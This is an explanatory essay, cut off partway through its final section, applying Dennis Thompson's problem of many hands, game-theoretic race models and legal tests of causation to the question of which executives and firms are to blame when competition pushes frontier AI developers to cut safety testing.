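# The problem of many hands and individual responsibility in the AI race

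## What is the problem of many hands, and how does an AI race raise it?

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of saying who is responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed in different ways. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, who named the problem, argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, and in such different ways, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any one of them. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he restated the problem for complex organisations in general, using as cases the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010 and the financial crisis that began in 2007.

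A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general AI models and compete to release them first. Their leaders often say that this competition makes them move faster than they think is safe. The pressure they describe is structural, meaning that it acts on every firm whatever its leaders would prefer. If the firms' joint pace leads to serious harm, many people will have contributed to it, and each will be able to point to somebody else. The engineer can point to a manager, the manager to the chief executive, and the chief executive to a rival company. Whether this reduces the blame each person deserves depends on what makes someone blameworthy.

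Thompson's phrase plays on "dirty hands", which the philosopher Michael Walzer used in 1973 for the possibility that public office requires people to do things that would be wrong in private life. In *The Problem of Many Hands*, a reprint of the original essay, Thompson (2004) complains that writers on dirty hands tend to picture an official who gathers the facts, agonises and acts alone. Modern governments rarely work like that. In a case of dirty hands, everyone knows who acted and the dispute is over whether the act was right, whereas in a case of many hands, people may agree that something went badly wrong and still be unable to say who was responsible. An AI race can involve both problems. A chief executive who says that she builds a dangerous technology because someone worse would otherwise build it first is making a dirty-hands claim, and whether it is true doesn't depend on how many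 people work for her.

### Blaming only the top, or only the organisation

Thompson rejects the two shortcuts people usually take when assigning blame after a public failure: blaming whoever is highest in the chain of authority, and blaming the organisation as a whole but not its members.

Blaming the person at the top is a problem partly because it can be unfair. Heads of large organisations have imperfect control over their subordinates, and some lose their jobs over failures they could not have prevented. More often, leaders keep their jobs. Officials say "I accept full responsibility" with surprising ease because, as Thompson explained in 1980, the statement reassures the public that someone is in charge, makes the speaker look courageous, and tends to end the inquiry into what the other officials did. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, adds that leaders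 who accept responsibility in this way typically suffer few consequences, at least in political organisations.

Thompson objects to blaming only the organisation, even though doing so seems to spare individuals from unfair blame and picks out the party with the most money to compensate victims and the most power to reform. He accepts fining a company or condemning what it did, and he thinks it makes little practical difference whether philosophers count a company as a moral agent in its own right. But if the organisation alone is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all blameless, so an employee who fought a bad decision is judged the same as one who pushed it through. The penalty still falls on individual members, and if it ignores what each one did, it gives them little reason to act better next time.

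Thompson illustrates the harm of not assigning individual responsibility with the commission that Congress set up after the attacks of September 2001. Its members interviewed hundreds of people, read thousands of documents and deliberately declined to assign individual blame. One of the two chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. The members instead reported findings such as a "failure of imagination", and described failures to share information and pool analysis without saying who was responsible for them. Thompson objects that a reformer cannot redesign an office without knowing which office-holder decided what, and what else that person could realistically have done. He does not complain that too few people lost their posts.

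### What it takes to be responsible

The word "responsible" has at least four senses, and the Gulf oil spill illustrates all of them. In April 2010 a deep-water rig drilling for the oil company BP exploded, killing eleven workers, and nearly five million barrels of crude oil escaped. A crew member who followed instructions that day may have helped cause the explosion without deserving any criticism. Managers who approved riskier pipes and casings than the company's own standards required may deserve blame. An inspector who started the following year had a duty to keep the next well safe, though she had no part in the explosion. The government held BP liable, making it manage the clean-up and compensate the victims while investigators and lawyers were still working out which companies and people were at fault.

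According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often conflate blame and liability. Thompson thinks we can blame one official more than another without implying that the first should pay more of the damages. Likewise, an AI developer might owe compensation for an accident nobody deserves blame for, and its executives might deserve blame for taking a risk that happened to hurt no one, so the firm owed no damages.

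Thompson's account of personal responsibility is about blame, and it has two conditions. A person is morally responsible for an outcome insofar as

1. the person's act or omission is a cause of the outcome, and
2. the person did not act, or fail to act, in ignorance or under compulsion.

For the causal condition, Thompson starts from the standard test that the outcome would not have happened but for what the person did or failed to do. He later amends it for cases in which someone else stood ready to do the same. *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* (Dobel 1988), a review of Thompson's 1987 book on political ethics, notes that Thompson himself calls the test "deliberately weak". Many people meet it, because meeting it only makes someone one causal factor among many. Calling someone a main cause requires a further judgement about what we expect of a person in that position. An oil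 executive may have contributed less to a blowout than the rig's crew did, and still be among its most important causes if what he did was a dereliction of duty.

Whether we can identify the individuals responsible also depends on how we describe the outcome. Thompson suggests that there may be no individual who caused the environmental damage in the Gulf, but several who failed to take the usual precautions while drilling the well. Similarly, it is nearly impossible to say who caused the AI race, but the question of who shortened a particular model's safety tests to release it before a competitor's has an answer, and there are probably messages that would help us find it.

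The second condition can be met to different degrees, since people can be more or less ignorant and more or less constrained. Dobel finds several ordinary intuitions in Thompson's judgements. People who fought a policy are less responsible than people who pushed it, and those with more knowledge, access or resources are more responsible than those with less. People also remain responsible for what they did in earlier jobs. In Thompson's view, Abe Beame, the mayor of New York during the city's fiscal crisis, deserves little blame for the harsh measures he had to take in office but a great deal for the accounting practices that led to the crisis, because he had earlier been the city's controller and its budget director. Likewise, an executive who moves from one AI company to another remains responsible for her decisions at the first.

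### The excuses

An excuse is different from a justification, though people often offer both at once. Suppose a driver goes through a red light. If she has a badly bleeding passenger, sees that the crossing is empty and drives on to reach the hospital, she has a justification, because it was not wrong to go in those circumstances. If her brakes fail without warning a week after a mechanic serviced them, she has an excuse. Her car should not have gone through the light, but she is not to blame. If she turned round at the wrong moment because her children were screaming in the back seat, she is to blame, though less than a driver who was reading his messages. An excuse that lowers blame without removing it, as in this last case, is called mitigation.

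AI firms' defences can shift from excuse to justification. A firm that says "a rival would have released it anyway" is offering an excuse, because it is trying to escape blame for something regrettable. If it says "a rival would have released something more dangerous", it is attempting a justification, because it is claiming that the release was right. Both claims might be true of the same decision, but they need different evidence. Showing that rivals were six weeks behind helps support the first claim, but it doesn't show that those rivals were careless, which would help support the second.

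Thompson sorted the excuses he found in the mouths of American officials by the condition that each one attacks, and asked when they eliminate responsibility and when they merely mitigate it. The graduate students who wrote Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of old study notes that their host warns readers not to rely on, give a list that fits what he wrote later. Three of the excuses attack the claim that the person was a cause:

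- "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Thompson calls this the excuse from alternative cause, and replies that if it clears one person it may have to clear everyone in turn.
- "It's not my job." This can succeed for someone whose post really does lie far from the decision, such as a payroll clerk at an AI company.
- "I only gave advice." Another person's later decision can break the link between an adviser and the result. How far it does so depends on how much influence the adviser had.

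Two more attack the claim that the person acted knowingly and freely:

- "I didn't know", or "I didn't foresee it."
- "I had no choice." Officials who say this usually mean that they did not choose the range of options in front of them, and Thompson thinks that this can reduce their blame but seldom ends the matter.

Ignorance is the weakest of these excuses for the people who run frontier developers. It excuses only someone who neither deliberately avoided knowing nor neglected to find out, and Thompson thinks the standard of care should depend partly on how much is at stake for society. In his view, an executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen it, if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. He gives an example that would fit an AI company. When people have strong incentives to finish a job as fast as possible, they are more likely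 to compromise on safety, and any competent official should expect this.

An executive who has publicly warned that advanced AI could do grave harm, and has said that competition is making her firm hurry, has shown that she has both parts of that knowledge. She can still truthfully say that she did not know this model would do this thing, but by Thompson's standard that is a weak excuse. It still has some force for a firm that looked hard for a specific danger, with decent methods and enough time, and did not find it.

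A more radical plea of ignorance is that nobody could have known what some machines would do. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, traces the term "responsibility gap" to a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias. Manufacturers are traditionally responsible for defects in their products. But a machine that acts autonomously may do things its manufacturer could neither foresee nor control, which makes it hard to hold the manufacturer responsible. Society then has to either ban such machines or accept that no one is responsible for some of what they do.

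Krook treats the problem of many hands as another way of looking at the responsibility gap. The two often occur together, but they are different problems. An inventor working alone could create a responsibility gap, and the problem of many hands can arise without any machine, as Thompson found in government offices. The gap also concerns what a system does once it is running, whereas people decide to release a system whose behavior nobody could predict, and to release it this month because a competitor was about to release one. Thompson's two conditions apply to that decision as usual.

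### Hands inside a firm and hands across a race

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem of many hands into computing in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three were treating errors as unavoidable "bugs", blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning its products while disclaiming liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer and colleagues including Nissenbaum, revised the list for machine learning, in which engineers train a system on data instead of writing out its rules.

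Nissenbaum begins with the company, where no single person makes all the decisions about a piece of software. Different groups of engineers write different parts and borrow others from outside, the finished system depends on other systems, and sometimes the hardware is at fault. The most visible cause of an accident may therefore be far from the decision that mattered.

Machine learning lengthens the chain of people involved. One group decides what a model should learn and chooses the data, and another may pick the type of model and the training procedure. Developers then train many versions and keep the one that scores best on their chosen measure, and yet another group monitors the model after release. A bias can enter with the data and grow at a later stage. Many developers also start from a large model that another company trained, which was itself the work of many people. Cooper and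 colleagues nonetheless think that engineers can trace such harms if they set out to, and they regard the difficulty as technical. If they are right, a good part of the difficulty in working out who is responsible inside an AI company comes from missing records.

The problem described so far involves each firm's researchers, engineers, managers and executives, together with its suppliers. An AI race adds a second level, because the risk comes partly from the pace that several firms set together. Unlike the companies that Cooper and colleagues discuss, which pass components to one another, rival frontier developers may share nothing. They still affect each other's safety, because each firm that moves fast gives the others a reason to hurry.

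Thompson defined the problem for the members of an organisation, so applying it to a whole market extends his idea, but his later cases come closer to this. At the well in the Gulf, BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean all made mistakes, and the official commission found that many of the decisions that raised the risk had also saved the companies time and money.

The rating agencies in the financial crisis are an even closer parallel. Banks paid firms such as Moody's to rate the securities they wanted to sell, and an agency that refused a good rating would soon have lost that client and probably others. Rating these securities brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse. Thompson considers whether the agencies' executives could say they had no choice, and answers that they could have revised their ratings earlier, as they eventually did with worse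 results for everyone. So he does not think commercial pressure on a firm clears the people inside it of responsibility. However, he does not ask what a single agency would have achieved by revising its ratings while the others kept theirs, which is a large part of the question for an AI company deciding whether to slow down by itself.

At this second level the two short cuts fail more completely than they do inside a firm. No one is in charge of a race, so no one can accept full responsibility for it, and the rivals do not form an organisation that makes decisions and could pay a fine. That leaves personal responsibility, but the leaders of each company can point to the other's decision as an excuse. Suppose one company brings a release forward by two months, and a second cuts its own tests to keep up and releases a model that causes harm. The first company's leaders can say that somebody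 else's decision came between their act and the harm, while the second's can say that the first left them no choice. If both excuses succeeded in full, no one would be responsible for a harm that would not have happened without both companies' decisions.

Thompson accepts that even after investigators have carefully assigned each person the blame they deserve, the total can look small compared with the damage. His remedy, which he calls prospective design responsibility, is to name people in advance who must monitor the structure and correct it, and who will be held accountable if they don't. A company in an AI race can create such a post internally, but it has no authority to create one for its rivals.

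## Is the race a trap that no single firm can leave?

When two rival companies blame each other for their haste, both may be right. According to the structural defence, each firm is responding sensibly to the others, the result is bad for all of them, and no firm could avoid it by behaving better.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He described a pasture open to everyone, where a herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it but shares the damage from overgrazing with all the other herdsmen. Suppose there are ten herdsmen, and each extra animal brings its owner 1 and does damage worth 2. The owner's share of the damage is only 0.2, so he gains 0.8 overall. If all ten add an animal, each gains 1 but loses 2, and all are worse off. A herdsman who holds back while the other nine add animals does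 worse still, because he loses 1.8 and gains nothing. In Hardin's words, each man is "locked into a system that compels him to increase his herd".

Hardin thought the same reasoning explained pollution, where people put something harmful into a shared space instead of taking something out. An AI company that releases a model before testing is finished is closer to this case, because it adds a risk that everyone shares while it keeps the revenue.

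In his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander collected many more cases, from arms races to sweatshops. In each, people competing for one thing can get ahead by sacrificing something else they value. Some do, and the rest have to follow or drop out. Soon everyone is in the same relative position as before, but without the thing they sacrificed. His purest example is an imaginary country whose citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses. Every citizen hates the rule but enforces it for fear of the others.

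One reader of Alexander commented on the Effective Altruism Forum that so much of what is wrong with the world "is the fault of no one". Alexander's examples don't show this. Nobody in them wanted the outcome, but people can be at fault for their part in an outcome they didn't want, as a speeding driver is for a crash.

People inside the AI companies describe their situation in similar terms. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing the whole field, which they say the world lacks. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI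 added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". His comment describes unwillingness to stop rather than inability, and the joint statement claims only that there is pressure.

### Two games that are easy to confuse

Social scientists distinguish situations in which each party's interests mostly match the group's from those in which they diverge. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (De Neufville, 2021), which summarizes a review he wrote with Seth Baum, puts common technical platforms in the first category and competitive AI races in the second. But people use the word "race" for at least two different games, and the difference matters when assigning blame.

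Suppose two labs must each choose whether to develop their next model carefully or quickly, without knowing the other's choice. Higher numbers mean a better result for a lab, counting everything it cares about.

| What the labs choose | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3 each | 4 each |
| One careful, one fast | 0 for the careful lab, 4 for the fast one | 0 for the careful lab, 3 for the fast one |
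| Both fast | 1 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab always does better by going fast. If its rival is careful, going fast gets it 4 instead of 3, and if its rival is fast, it gets 1 instead of 0. So both labs go fast and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. If a lab thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, it can expect 3*p* from being careful and 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1 from going fast. Going fast is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so more trust wouldn't help, even if the lab were certain that its rival would be careful.

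In the assurance game, or stag hunt, a lab with a careful rival would rather be careful too than pull ahead, but it still does better by going fast if its rival does. If *p* is the probability that the rival is careful, being careful is now worth 4*p* and going fast is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, so being careful is better whenever *p* is greater than one half. When both labs are careful, or both are fast, neither has a reason to switch alone.

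A chief executive who says she would gladly slow down if her rivals did is describing the assurance game. Her excuse for racing is that she expected them to race too. Whether that excuse is any good depends on whether she had reason to expect this and on what she did to make their racing less likely. A lab that hid its plans from its rivals, or refused inspections that they had offered to accept as well, helped create the distrust it now cites.

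The prisoner's dilemma provides a weaker excuse than it seems to. Going fast was the firm's best move whatever its rivals did, so it would have gone fast even if they had slowed down, as it says it wants everyone to do. Its motive then would have been to gain an advantage, which fear of being left behind cannot explain. Having supported rules that bind her own firm as well as its rivals would count in the executive's favour, because only an outside penalty changes the best move. Hardin recommended the same remedy for the pasture, which he called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

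### What makes restraint a better bet

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out what would make AI companies more likely to be careful together. All three were then at OpenAI. They count a company as cooperating if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, which includes testing systems before release and being willing to delay them. Companies can cooperate in this sense and go on competing over everything else. Five factors favour it:

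- **High trust:** each company is more confident that the others will cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** all of them gain a lot if they all cooperate.
- **Low exposure:** a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by exploiting the others' restraint.
- **Shared downside:** all of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Trust is the probability *p* in the calculations above, and the other factors are the payoffs. Changing one payoff can make a big difference. If being careful against a fast rival would ruin a lab, making the payoff −4 instead of 0, being careful in the assurance game is the better choice only if the lab is more than five-sixths sure that its rival will be careful too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine that cut the reward for overtaking a careful rival from 4 to 2 would turn the game into an assurance game, and being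 careful would then be the better choice whenever the rival was more likely than not to be careful.

The factors also affect one another. A company that shares information about its intentions and conduct is easier to trust, and when others trust it, it has more reason to trust them. Distrust spreads in the same way. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from being first to market, don't race each other to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies pay more of the cost of their own failures.

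They also argue that the companies have a reason to build ways to cooperate, since each expects to gain from a better outcome. The US nuclear industry did this by setting up an institute that inspects plants and shares good practice, and the chemical industry set up a programme called Responsible Care. Most observers think the nuclear scheme worked better, perhaps because a government regulator could monitor it and impose penalties. If an AI company says that competition has trapped it but has put no money or effort into a way out, there is some reason to doubt how much it wants to leave.

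A table with one round of choices probably makes cooperation look harder than it is. Real companies interact repeatedly, so they can build trust early and retaliate against a firm that breaks it. Very rapid progress would weaken this effect, because a short race is more like a single round. Askell and colleagues also admit that their two options are too simple. Companies can be more or less careful, can fail to invest in safety without deciding to, and may disagree about whether somebody has broken an agreement.

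### More firms, more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of arriving first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, the model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that unsafe development could end in catastrophe.

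The main result is that as more firms enter the race, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety. This happens even if the industry's total money and computing power stay the same, so splitting them between more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is the strongest form of the structural claim, because even a firm that understands the danger and cares about its own survival keeps racing.

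The same model gives less support to the idea that no single firm can change anything. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Making the commitment believable is the hard part. A firm that could have made such a commitment but didn't can't blame its rivals' pace entirely on the market.

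The number of firms also depends partly on people's choices. Anyone who founds a frontier lab adds to the pressure on the others. If she later argues that the pressure left her little room to act differently, her position is somewhat like that of Mayor Beame, who inherited a fiscal crisis he had helped cause in earlier posts.

### Which game the frontier developers are playing

The answer may depend on the decision. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI systems on scenarios from game theory, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as assurance games. If that is right, competitive pressure might be a decent excuse for a company to train its next model, but a poor one for skipping a safety test that its rivals would gladly have run too.

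Whether the race is a trap also depends on how dangerous the technology is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, shows this with a simple model. The outcome in which nobody builds very powerful AI has a value of zero. A lab that builds it alone gains *W* if it succeeds, but with probability *q* it fails and everyone, including the lab, loses *D*. If its rival is holding back, the lab does better to hold back too once *qD* is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*, that is, once *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 10 per cent if the loss is nine times as large as the gain, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as large. The race is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and an assurance game above it, because a lab whose rival is building still does better to build too, as it would suffer from the rival's failure even if it stayed out.

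According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more. An executive who believes that and still calls the race a prisoner's dilemma implies that doom would be less than nine times as bad as winning would be good. Some executives may value winning that much. One reader of the post pointed out that fast progress could determine whether a particular person dies of old age or lives more or less for ever. That might explain why such a person races, but it is a poor excuse for imposing the risk on everybody else.

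If the danger is small enough, there may be no trap. In each round of the race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get only 1 each. Game theorists call this deadlock, and players who both choose to be unsafe are getting what they want. Both players would have done better to be safe throughout only if the risk that builds up over the whole race passes about 13 per cent. Firms in deadlock could still do terrible harm to outsiders, but their leaders could not honestly say they would prefer a slower race.

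*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) offers a fuller model, in which two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If this risk is low, only racing is stable. If it is moderate, racing and joint restraint can each be stable, and two equally capable firms that start at the limit of what is safe generally prefer restraint. If it is high, racing is unstable, because the leading firm gains by holding back for a while even if its rival never does. Faster safety research and more patient firms both make restraint easier to sustain.

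The AI race differs from Hardin's pasture, where there are many herdsmen and none can do much alone to protect the land. A few companies train the most capable AI models, and they can watch one another's releases. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends only on the leading firm, so a leader that pauses reduces the risk until its rival catches up. Firms near the front can less plausibly claim than firms at the back that they are only keeping up with a pace others set.

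However, rivals can't see everything a company has developed, because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a capability and deploying it, a firm that abandons restraint can build a lead before its rival notices, and at moderate levels of risk a long enough delay makes joint restraint collapse. Distrust between AI companies can therefore be reasonable. But each company also decides how much to tell the others about its unreleased models, and secrecy about them makes the distrust worse.

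The assurance game seems the better description of a race between companies whose leaders mean what they say about the danger. It may not describe a company whose leaders think the danger is negligible, and one such company near the front would give the others good reason to doubt that everyone will hold back.

### What rivalry with China changes

Executives and commentators often answer that the real race is with China. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. A country that pauses alone therefore becomes less secure, and each side cuts safety to the minimum. This result depends on the formula having no term for a disaster that would hit both countries. The paper justifies the omission by treating defeat by an opponent as an immediate danger and losing control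 of AI as a more distant one. The conclusion no longer follows for a government that thinks both dangers are close.

States could also be in an assurance game if the payoffs include shared disaster. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues this about the United States and China, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

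In the LessWrong model, how bad it would be to lose doesn't affect the threshold at which the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, but it does affect how much each side must trust the other to hold back. Suppose the chance of doom is 10 per cent, doom would be twenty times as bad as winning would be good, and each side is equally likely to win if both race. If losing would be as bad as winning would be good, a country should hold back if it thinks its opponent is more than 45 per cent likely to do the same. If losing would be five times as bad, it needs to be about 71 per cent sure. Rivalry with China therefore gives American firms a better excuse than rivalry with each other does, because losing to China would be worse and a company can't negotiate a treaty or send inspectors abroad.

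Still, competition with China seldom explains a particular release date, though it may be a reason to keep the American AI industry ahead. If a firm in San Francisco shortens its safety tests to release a model before another American firm, it is responding to that firm, so competition with China doesn't excuse the decision.

### From predicting a choice to excusing it

If racing is a firm's best move, the model predicts that the firm will race, however little it would lose by slowing down. In a numerical example from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm with a small lead can either race from the start or slow to the rate of safety progress until its rival, which never slows, catches up. Racing earns the leader 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profits, and slowing down first earns it 0.3396, about 1.5 per cent less. These numbers are illustrative, and the real cost of slowing down could be far higher,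 but nobody would accept that a firm had no choice because the alternative would have cost it 1.5 per cent.

The payoffs also reflect what a firm wants, and someone can deserve blame for what they want. In the same model, a disaster matters to the firms only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms gave any weight to society's losses. So a firm might be trapped partly because it gives no weight to other people's lives, and that would hardly excuse it. Askell and colleagues also treat companies as if they cared only about profit, to study a bad case. They don't believe this of real companies, and they warn that treating companies this way can help make it true.

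Hardin compared the herdsman to a bank robber, who acts as if the bank were a commons. Society forbids and punishes robbery because appealing to the robber's sense of responsibility would not work alone. The prediction that people will rob banks if nothing stops them is a good reason to have the law, but no one thinks it makes robbers blameless. If a herdsman has a better excuse than a robber, it is that his family would go hungry without the extra animal, and Hardin's calculation doesn't depend on whether they would.

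## Is a firm less to blame if a rival would have done the same?

A bank robber would get no credit for showing that another gang had planned to rob the same bank that afternoon. AI executives make a similar excuse when they say a rival was about to release much the same model anyway, but theirs is harder to dismiss because rivals often do release something similar within months. Thompson thinks we hear this excuse more from officials than from private people because it is more likely to be true of officials, who can often replace one another. The same may hold for companies building nearly the same product.

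### If the excuse clears one firm, it clears them all

Suppose Lab A and Lab B release the same dangerous system on the same morning. Either release alone would let criminals shut down a large city's hospitals, and they do. Lab A's executives say their release changed nothing, because B's would have led to the same attack. That puts the responsibility on B, but B's executives can say the same about A. Each excuse works only if the other lab is responsible, and if we accept both, nobody is responsible. This is Thompson's reply to the excuse, applied to two labs.

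Thompson's reply depends on the assumption that somebody must be responsible. This is safe as a claim about causes, since something must have caused the attack. *Causation in the Law*, an encyclopedia entry, uses the same reasoning to argue that a test of causation must be wrong if it rules out the only two candidates, because the harm would then have no cause. But the assumption is less safe when applied to blame, because some disasters are nobody's fault. Given Thompson's reply, the labs can't deny that they caused the attack, but they might still have some other excuse.

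### Causes that were not necessary

Courts usually decide whether an act caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the act. This works well in ordinary cases but fails when an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that more than one sufficient cause was present. *Causation in the Law* gives the example of two hunters who independently shoot a third through the heart at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so by the "but for" test neither hunter caused his death. By the same test, neither of the two labs would count as a cause of the harm.

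The philosopher John Mackie suggested applying the test to both acts together. If neither hunter had fired, the victim would have lived, so the two shots together are the cause. The objection is that the hunters did not act together and may not have known of each other. In the AI case, Mackie's answer would be that the industry caused the attack, from which we learn nothing about A or B individually.

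The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a revised test that Thompson adopts. An act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had there been no other sufficient act. If Lab B had not released its system, the attack would have depended on Lab A's release, so A's release is a cause. B's release is a cause for the same reason.

Hart and Honoré also introduced a more general test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed and named NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act is a cause of an outcome if it belongs to some set of conditions that

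1. all actually existed,
2. were together sufficient for the outcome, and
3. would not have been sufficient without the act.

For Lab A, the set might contain its release, the criminals' plan and the weak security of the hospitals' computers. Together, those conditions were enough for the attack, but the plan and the weak security would not have been enough without A's release. B's release isn't in the set, so it can't make A's redundant. A second set, with B's release in place of A's, shows that B was also a cause.

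The NESS test also covers harms that no single firm could produce. Suppose five labs are racing, and three racing labs would be enough to make the whole field cut its safety tests to a dangerous level. No single lab is sufficient, and none is necessary, because four would remain if it stopped. But each lab belongs to a set of three that is sufficient and would not be sufficient without it, so all five are causes under the test.

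The NESS test counts many people as causes of a harm. *Causation in the Law* gives the example of someone who sells a gun to a killer who could easily have got another. By the NESS test the seller helped cause the death, though Hart and Honoré were reluctant to treat such help as straightforwardly causal. In an AI race, the test would include chip makers, investors and perhaps millions of paying customers. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a definition of causation that could narrow this group by considering what is normal, because people's judgements about causes depend on it. Skipping a standard safety test would then stand out as a cause more than paying for a chatbot would. Counting so many people as causes is also less of a problem for blame than it looks, since for Thompson causing an outcome only makes a person a candidate for blame.

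### The rival who was ready but did not act

Two labs will seldom release the same system at the same time. More often, Lab A releases it and Lab B would have done so a few months later. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because A's act forestalls B's. The NESS test handles it easily. Wright requires the conditions in the set to have actually occurred, and B's release never did, so A's release is still the cause even though B was ready to release.

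Whether that should satisfy us morally is a harder question, and international criminal lawyers meet it often, because people who commit atrocities usually belong to groups with plenty of willing substitutes. Stewart (2012), in *Overdetermined Atrocities*, compares four cases:

- **The bombing of Dresden in 1945.** About 8,000 Allied airmen took part, and the firestorm would have killed tens of thousands of civilians without any one of them.
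- **Companies in apartheid South Africa.** If one company had refused to do business with the government, others would have filled the gap.
- **Thomas Lubanga.** The International Criminal Court convicted this Congolese warlord of recruiting child soldiers. His lawyer argued that the men who made him their leader did not need him for that.
- **Viktor Bout.** He sold weapons to both sides in Angola's civil war, and later said, "If I didn't do it, someone else would."

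The usual way to separate these cases is to imagine the world without the person's act and add nothing in its place. If we remove one bomber from the Dresden raid, the others are still in the air, so the outcome was overdetermined. If we remove Bout's weapons, Angola has fewer weapons, unless we also imagine sales that other dealers never made. By this rule Bout made a difference, and so did Lab A if Lab B had not yet released anything.

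Stewart accepts the rule as the best explanation of the distinction but doubts that it answers Bout. If somebody else would certainly have sold the weapons, why should it matter so much that Bout sold them first? The distinction is also hard to apply. Stewart's examples are bombers still over the English Channel and arms dealers already trying to win Bout's customers. An AI lab that has trained a rival model and is halfway through testing it is a similarly unclear case.

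Courts have not found a good answer either. International judges say that an accomplice's act need not have been necessary for the crime but "must have made a difference". Stewart thinks this phrase is close to meaningless, because the only way to contribute to a result is to cause it. National courts often ask whether the harm would have happened exactly as it did without the defendant's act. By that test, a woman who paints a vase blue helps cause its destruction when somebody else smashes it, because the fragments would otherwise have been a different colour. If the description of the harm includes its date, almost everything that came before it is a cause.

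Stewart thinks the NESS test does better, but worries that it could implicate whole populations. The militias in Lubanga's war earned money from a mineral used in laptops and phones, so people who bought those devices might belong to a sufficient set. He doesn't solve this problem, but he is sure that people like Bout and the Dresden airmen should have to answer for what they did. Courts have tried businessmen who supplied atrocities, including sellers of the gas used at Auschwitz. For AI companies, these cases show only that a seller can't clear himself by pointing to other sellers, because a company that misjudges a risk is not much like sellers who were accused of knowing what their customers were doing.

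Another response is to judge people by the risks they take, and some legal theorists would punish wrongful risk-taking whether or not harm followed. Each member of a firing squad would then be guilty as soon as he pulled the trigger. International criminal law doesn't go that far, and Stewart defends it for giving weight to harm. We would be appalled by a driver who killed a child and felt no worse than if he had merely driven badly. But moral criticism can take account of both the risk and the harm. If a lab released a system that it believed was unsafe, its executives risked other people's lives whatever B was planning, and the excuse from alternative cause doesn't answer that criticism.

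The philosopher Jonathan Glover made the excuse more troubling by arguing that if an atrocity is going to happen anyway, even a small harm from refusing seems to favour taking part. An airman who dropped his bombs on empty fields outside Dresden might have faced a court martial and left his family without an income, and still saved nobody. An AI executive could likewise say that if she held back, her staff would lose their jobs and the public would be in exactly as much danger. That argument would justify her decision, not just excuse it. But if holding back would make the public even slightly safer, she has to weigh that gain against the jobs.

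### When nobody is responsible

It is possible for nobody to be responsible for an outcome, though Thompson treats this as absurd in his reply. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees hold a person responsible for an outcome if she acted autonomously, her conduct was a cause by the NESS test, and she had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing. A responsibility void is an outcome for which nobody meets all three conditions.

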